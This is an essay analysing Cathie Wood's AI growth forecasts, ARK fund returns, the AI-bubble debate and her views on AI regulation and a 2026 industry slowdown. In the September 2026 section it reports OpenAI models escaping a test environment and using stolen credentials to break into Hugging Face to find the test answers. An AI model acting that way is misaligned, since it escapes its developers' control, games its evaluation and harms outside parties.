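Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms using AI intensively was similar to that at other firms. Danish researchers found a similar drop among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI. In the United States, *The Early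 Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

So far, this fits ARK's view that AI will displace some workers without causing mass unemployment, but it fits the economists' slower forecasts equally well. It is also a weak test of the Citrini scenario, because that scenario depends on companies using AI far more heavily than most do today.

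### ARK's record

ARK has been better at predicting that technology will get cheaper than at predicting when people will use it. Its expectation that AI costs would keep falling steeply has held up well. Wood said on the Milken Institute panel that the cost of training AI had fallen by 75% and the cost of running it by up to 95%, apparently per year. The Federal Reserve paper gives some support for this, since a threefold gain in efficiency cuts costs by two-thirds even before chips get cheaper.

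ARK's best-known missed forecast is for robotaxis. Wood admits that ARK was too aggressive, and told Morningstar in early 2026 that Elon Musk had genuinely expected to have them by 2018 or 2019. She now thinks the technology is ready and regulation is the obstacle. In the same interview, she repeated Musk's aim of having driverless Teslas in 25–50% of major American cities by the end of the year, and thought the top of that range was likely if federal rules replaced state ones. In October, robotaxis were still a small business for Tesla. Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events* reports that Winton's team at ARK expects robotaxis to be commonplace in major cities around the world by 2027.

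At the Milken panel, Goolsbee used driverless cars as a warning about AI in general. Fifteen years ago, he said, many people expected every professional driver in America to be out of work within five years, because they assumed that the technology would keep improving at the same rate. Wood replied that innovation happens slowly and then all at once. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict when the sudden change will come, and it could be used to excuse almost any delay.

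ARK's forecast of industrial robot sales for 2025 was also far too high. Wright's law doesn't predict dates, and the 7.3% growth forecast depends heavily on them, so ARK's weakness in predicting timing matters more than its success in predicting costs.

ARK's forecast for SpaceX looks better. Wood told the panel that ARK's model put the company's 2030 value at $2.5 trillion, while reports in May put its value at its coming stock market listing at $1.75–2 trillion. That would be 70–80% of ARK's figure four years early. It shows that investors now share some of ARK's optimism, though SpaceX still has to earn enough to justify the valuation. ARK's broadest forecasts, including the $200 trillion forecast from 2023, can't be checked until 2030.

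### The fund's returns

ARKK more than doubled in 2020, then fell by about a quarter in 2021 and 67% in 2022. Someone who invested $100 at the end of 2020 had about $25 two years later. In February 2024, the research firm Morningstar estimated that ARK's ETFs had lost their shareholders $14.3 billion over ten years, mostly through ARKK. In City A.M.'s *Cathie Wood on losing $14bn*, Wood called this "very disingenuous and very unsophisticated" and said the fund had returned more than 10% a year since it began. She blamed its losses on a volatile economy and high interest rates, and said ARK can't stop people from buying an ETF.

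Both sides can be roughly right, because a fund can have a positive return even if most of its investors lose money. Suppose a fund holds $1 million and doubles to $2 million. Investors attracted by the gain add $10 million, and the fund then falls 40%, to $7.2 million. Someone who held it throughout is up 20%, but investors as a group put in $11 million and have lost $3.8 million. Many people bought ARKK after its large gains in 2020, so Morningstar's figure describes their results better than the fund's average return does.

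Wood's figure was also rather high. ARKK returned 122% between 2014 and the end of 2023, or about 9% a year, while the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms, returned 330%. The fund has since recovered somewhat. In January 2026, Morningstar ranked it the fifth-best-performing stock ETF of 2025, and ARK's funds took four of the top five places.

None of this is much evidence about whether the economy will grow by 7%. ARKK had its best year in 2020, when the world economy shrank. The fund owns fairly few companies, and their volatile share prices depend on interest rates and on what investors already expect. At the Milken panel, Evans gave the example of mobile phone networks, where data use has grown many thousandfold but the share prices of the companies that built the networks "have gone nowhere for 25 years". Wood could be right about AI and still own companies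 that don't benefit much from it, or pay too much for those that do.

### Is AI a bubble?

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres will need investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. He calculates that this would be a larger share of the economy than the railway boom, although Wood's figure for railways is 5–6%. Five of the largest technology companies are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than the cash their businesses bring in. They are therefore relying more on leases, private loans and other outside finance, which can spread losses to more people if demand is lower than expected.

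Wood, who was a portfolio manager during the dot-com boom, told the Milken panel that the AI boom is different. She said that in 1999 the technology wasn't ready and cost too much, yet there was "not a care in the world". In her view, the technology now works at a low enough cost, and she finds it comforting that everyone is worried about a bubble. She also said that public markets no longer reward companies for promising bigger losses, and that investors still neglect health-care companies using AI, which they wouldn't do in a real bubble.

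Zoe Cruz, a former president of Morgan Stanley, told the panel that she had been worried well before the 2008 financial crisis, and it happened anyway. She thought the stock market was already at bubble valuations, with a price-to-earnings ratio in the high 30s, compared with the low 30s before the 1929 crash. The moderator, James Mackintosh, mentioned that shares in the shoe company Allbirds had risen sevenfold when it decided to move into AI, which doesn't suggest that investors were being cautious.

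Wood's argument is stronger on how much the equipment is being used. She told Morningstar that much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s sat unused for years, whereas every AI chip is now in use. Evans agreed that data centres are sold out and thought demand for today's models could fill twice as many, but he doubted that the companies building those models would make much money. Mallaby called AI "an A+ technology and a C- business model". He noted that only about 5% of OpenAI's roughly 900 million users pay, and he worried about circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers depend on one another for revenue. He didn't think AI as a whole was a bubble, but he expected some companies to collapse.

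A crash would probably hurt ARK's funds more than the American economy. Using the Federal Reserve's model, Furman found that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second if the data-centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared. That would not cause a recession, though Furman stresses that this is only one model. A crash would do much more to undermine ARK's growth forecast, which depends on investment rising until 2030. Wood told Morningstar that the biggest risk to ARK's forecasts is a severe worldwide slump, which would slow production and delay the fall in costs.

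## What has Wood said about AI regulation and AI danger?

Wood named a slump as the biggest risk, even though Morningstar's interviewer had suggested regulation as a possible answer. She thinks governments regulate new technology too much, but her best-known remarks on AI rules are short and mostly about timing. In them she objects to heavy regulation in general and names no law, so they don't show what she thinks of specific measures such as the EU's AI Act or SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024.

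In 2023, Wood thanked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on Twitter (now X) for his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Andreessen argued that AI has no goals of its own and won't decide to kill anyone, and that fears that it will lead to harmful regulation. In the tweet, quoted in TheStreet's *Cathie Wood Thanks Billionaire Entrepreneur for His Bold Perspective*, Wood called AI "an even more profound platform shift" and didn't mention regulation. Her thanks show that she liked the essay, but she may not have agreed with all of it.

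Wood first compared AI rules with internet rules on a visit to Toronto in July 2024, according to *AI is tech sector's 'biggest catalyst' for innovation* (Deschamps and Shin, 2024). "There was a lot of talk about regulation back then," she said of the 1990s. If governments had acted on it, she said, "We wouldn't have Uber or Airbnb or anything like that." She said the technology industry was focused on a "light touch" for AI.

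Around the time Trump returned to office, Wood welcomed his plans for deregulation. Coinlive, summarising a Bloomberg report, quotes her saying that a new regulatory regime focused mainly on crypto and AI "would make a lot of sense".

Her clearest statement came on Bloomberg TV in late January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with a cheap AI model. She said American regulation had "started to intrude" on a technology that is now "where the internet was in the early 1990s", and added, "Now is not the time to regulate it heavily," as Catelli (2025) reported in *Cathie Wood welcomes AI competition as DeepSeek could lower costs*. She didn't say which rules she meant. The main federal one had been President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Trump had revoked it on 20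 January, so little federal AI regulation remained when she spoke.

In May 2025, Wood said the United States "was at risk of losing innovation" and gave the example of crypto under Gary Gensler, the former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (Kollmeyer, *Here's the most unappreciated AI beneficiary right now*, 2025). In her January 2026 letter, she wrote that deregulation was releasing innovation across the economy, most of all in AI and digital assets, and credited David Sacks, Trump's adviser on both. In September 2026, while promoting her venture fund in Australia, she said that "Europe is so tied up in regulation" (Michael West Media, *Investors undervaluing the life-changing power of AI*, 2026).

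Across these remarks, Wood argues that AI is as young as the internet was in the early 1990s, that light rules let the internet grow, and that heavy rules now would slow growth in the United States and cause the country to lose its lead.

### Is AI as young as the internet was?

Wood's own research makes this doubtful. In the January letter, she says consumers are adopting AI twice as fast as they adopted the internet in the 1990s. If AI in January 2025 was where the internet was in 1993, and has moved twice as fast since, it would reach the equivalent of about 1997 by late 2026. Congress passed its first big internet laws in 1996, followed by laws on online copyright and children's privacy in 1998. AI is also far more widely used than this timetable suggests. Roughly 10 million people were online in 1993, while ChatGPT alone has about 900 million users.

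But a technology can be popular long before anyone knows what rules it needs. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The government then had to propose amendments to cover general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, and the bill died in January 2025 without becoming law. This is a good reason to write rules that governments can easily revise, but a weaker reason to have no rules. Wood also didn't say how to tell when AI will be old enough to regulate.

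### Did light rules let the internet grow?

The US government mostly regulated the early internet lightly. The Clinton administration declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead online, and a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Social media could hardly exist in its present form without that protection. But Section 230 is itself regulation, and it helped companies by settling who was liable for what. Federal rules also made telephone companies let customers attach modems to their lines, which is how most homes first got online.

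Uber and Airbnb are odd examples for Wood. Cities regulated taxis and lodgings heavily long before either company existed, and both grew anyway, often by ignoring or fighting those rules. Many cities have since written new ones. New York's rules on short-term rentals are so strict that most of Airbnb's short-stay listings in the city disappeared in 2023. Wood could fairly reply that the new rules came after people had seen what the services did. If every city had strictly enforced its taxi laws in 2010, Uber might well have failed.

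The comparison with the early internet is weakest on what happens if things go wrong. The early internet's failures were mostly problems such as fraud, spam and viruses, which people could deal with afterwards, so waiting to regulate did little harm. Many people who want AI regulated now are worried about harms that nobody could undo. Suppose strict rules would permanently lower economic output by 2.5%, about what the economy would lose if growth were half a percentage point slower for five years. Even counting only lost output, the rules would be worth having if they cut the chance of human extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Counting lives as well, a much smaller cut would be enough. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero, as Wood appears to, will still reject the rules. The history of the internet can't settle whether she is right.

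### Would heavy rules cost growth and American leadership?

The AI Act isn't the original reason Europe has produced few leading AI companies. Its first provisions took effect only in February 2025, when American companies were already well ahead. Older privacy rules may have held Europe back, but so did having less venture capital and a market split between many countries and languages.

China is a harder case for Wood. Since 2023 its government has required companies to register public chatbots and put them through security assessments. Yet she told Morningstar that many experts think China's most advanced models are only about six months behind those of the United States, and that ARK's research supports this estimate. Tight control hasn't stopped China from becoming America's closest rival. But its rules mostly concern political content, and its government also promotes AI, so China's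 experience is weak evidence about the drawbacks of strict safety rules.

A six-month lead is also small enough to lose, which helps Wood's case. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary programme that gives the government access to new models up to 30 days before companies share them with other trusted partners. Officials had earlier considered 90 days. If every American release were delayed and China's were not, a 30-day wait would cut a six-month lead to five months, and a 90-day wait would cut it to three. That is the lead in released products, though, and the laboratories could keep developing the next model during the wait.

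Wood hasn't made the best argument for her side in these interviews. Internet Governance Project (2026) objects to national-security officials reviewing a communications technology before its release, even voluntarily. It argues that AI's ability to find software flaws threatens every user, not just the government, and that the real risk is the militarisation of AI. This objection would hold even if reviews didn't slow growth at all, because it is about who controls the technology.

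Lord Holmes, who introduced an AI regulation bill in the UK's House of Lords in 2023, argues that regulation is compatible with innovation because clear rules give investors certainty and give the public a reason to trust the technology. His bill would also let companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision, as Britain's financial regulator already does with new financial services. ARK's forecast depends on companies and households adopting AI much faster than they have so far. If distrust is part of what holds them back, some rules could speed up growth. But a badly designed rule doesn't help anyone, even if it is clear, and the paperwork is hardest on the start-ups that Wood expects to create the new jobs.

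### Does ARK's growth forecast assume deregulation?

Wood discussed growth and deregulation with Bloomberg on 22 January 2026, the day after "Big Ideas" came out. Bloomberg's *Ark Invest CEO and CIO Cathie Wood Talks Tech, Tesla and Deregulation* introduces the interview, and Dailymotion has a transcript. She credited growth of more than 7% to the five innovation platforms and discussed deregulation separately. She expected deregulation, along with lower taxes, inflation and interest rates, to raise the return on investment in the United States compared with other countries. That would affect where companies invest more than how fast the world economy grows. In her letter, she also expected deregulation to help speed up American growth in the second half of 2026.

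The interviewers asked what further deregulation she wanted. She called it a matter of "constant chipping away", then talked about medicine and energy without mentioning any AI law. She praised the Food and Drug Administration for deciding that monoclonal antibodies, a common type of drug, no longer need animal testing. She said American electricity would be 40% cheaper today if the government hadn't driven up the cost of building nuclear plants from the 1970s on. In her view, new nuclear plants would offset some of the rise in electricity prices that data centres are causing.

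The forecast doesn't formally assume deregulation, but parts of it need regulators to cooperate. Robotaxis need permission to drive, data centres need power plants and grid connections, and new drugs need approval. Wood is attracted to data centres in orbit partly because, as she told Morningstar, "there are no regulations in space". That isn't quite true, since an American company needs government licences to launch a rocket and to use radio frequencies, but putting data centres in orbit would avoid disputes with people who live near them.

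Her strongest complaint is about health care. She told Morningstar that American regulators are strangling the sector with "too much focus on safety, and not enough on efficacy". She probably means that regulators give too little weight to what patients lose by waiting, since a literal demand for more focus on efficacy would be a strange way to ask for faster approvals. The large trials that show whether a drug works are usually the slowest and most expensive part of developing it. Her point about waiting is serious, because people who die waiting for a good drug mostly don't make the news, unlike people injured by a bad one.

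ARK's forecasts also depend on regulators. Wood told Morningstar that AI would cut the time needed to develop a drug from 13 years to eight or less, and by September her estimate was five. AI can speed up the search for a promising molecule, but it can do less to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for several years. To meet Wood's timelines, regulators would have to accept shorter trials or other kinds of evidence.

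The Trump administration had considered AI rules similar to the FDA's system for approving medicines, according to the Internet Governance Project. Given what Wood thinks of the FDA's caution, she would probably have opposed them.

### The September 2026 slowdown call

Wood's most detailed comments on AI danger came after a summer of alarming news. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he was leaving. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.

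Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that work on risks could keep up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators and to work with the government on safety standards. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, McKay (2026) judged that none of the plan's three steps would be much of a slowdown by itself.

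Wood called AI leaders' promise to slow down a positive step that would help protect the industry's development, according to *AI危機丨女股神:巨頭承諾放緩開發 對技術發展具正面意義*, a Chinese-language report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. Having lived through the technology and telecoms bubble, she was glad to see leaders warning about the risks this time. She said that understanding a problem is half of solving it, almost the same thing she had said in Toronto two years earlier. But when two Anthropic researchers warned that the risk of AI killing people was growing, she called the idea absurd, though she thought their warnings were an excellent opportunity to draw the world's attention to cybersecurity.

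This put her at odds with Trump, whose deregulation she usually praises. He called the talk of danger a hoax and said the only control AI needs is a strong president. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a wider industry split over a coordinated slowdown. Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026) reported that Ng, an AI researcher, also dismissed the warnings, calling them science fiction and a publicity campaign to shape regulation. Ng and Wood agree about extinction, but if he is right about the motive, there is much less reason to welcome the leaders' warnings.

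Wood's two reactions are hard to reconcile. Amodei listed rogue AI among his reasons for slowing down, along with crime, terrorism and economic disruption, so the leaders she praised share some of the fear she called absurd. She may accept the more familiar dangers and reject only the idea that AI could kill people on a large scale. The Hong Kong report includes no argument from her against that idea.

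The Hugging Face break-in was both a cyberattack and a case of AI acting outside its developer's control, so cybersecurity isn't a separate subject. Better security would make companies harder to break into, but it wouldn't stop a model from attempting a break-in. One break-in is far from human extinction, but it shows that the problem the researchers worry about already exists in a mild form.

The comparison with the dot-com bubble has a similar weakness. Worry can make a crash less likely because nervous investors pay less for shares, but it doesn't make dangerous AI safer unless developers change how they build it.

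Companies may also find it hard to keep their promise. Experts told Fortune that no single company can credibly slow down, because it would fall behind less careful rivals. The laboratories therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders asking governments and outside institutions for restraint they couldn't manage alone. Wood welcomed the promise, but in her reported comments she didn't say whether governments should enforce it. ARK's funds own shares in companies that Amodei, Altman and Musk run, so she had a reason to prefer that they set the terms of any slowdown.

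### Shortages and spending in November

On 6 November, just after a sell-off in AI shares had pushed the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite more than 10% below its peak, Wood told CNBC that she expected shares to keep rising in 2027, according to 金融界's *别人恐慌她却安心！“木头姐”：市场越担心AI泡沫，我对牛市越有信心* (2026). She accepted that the rising cost of finance was an important risk for technology companies. She also thought that a slowdown caused by limits on infrastructure could make AI companies spend with more discipline and leave the industry stronger, according to IBTimes UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* (2026).

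That is a reasonable view for an investor. A company that can't get enough power or chips has to choose its best projects, and is less likely to build data centres that stand empty. But a shortage doesn't make AI safer the way a deliberate slowdown might. A company with too few chips can keep training its most powerful model by serving fewer customers. Wood doesn't seem to want the shortage to last, since she supports the nuclear plants that would ease it and ARK forecasts that data-centre investment will nearly triple by 2030.

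Wood has endorsed voluntary restraint as a way to slow AI down and has seen some benefit in physical limits, but her remarks on legal limits have been about keeping them light. Even the federal rules she wants for self-driving cars are meant to help the cars spread faster.
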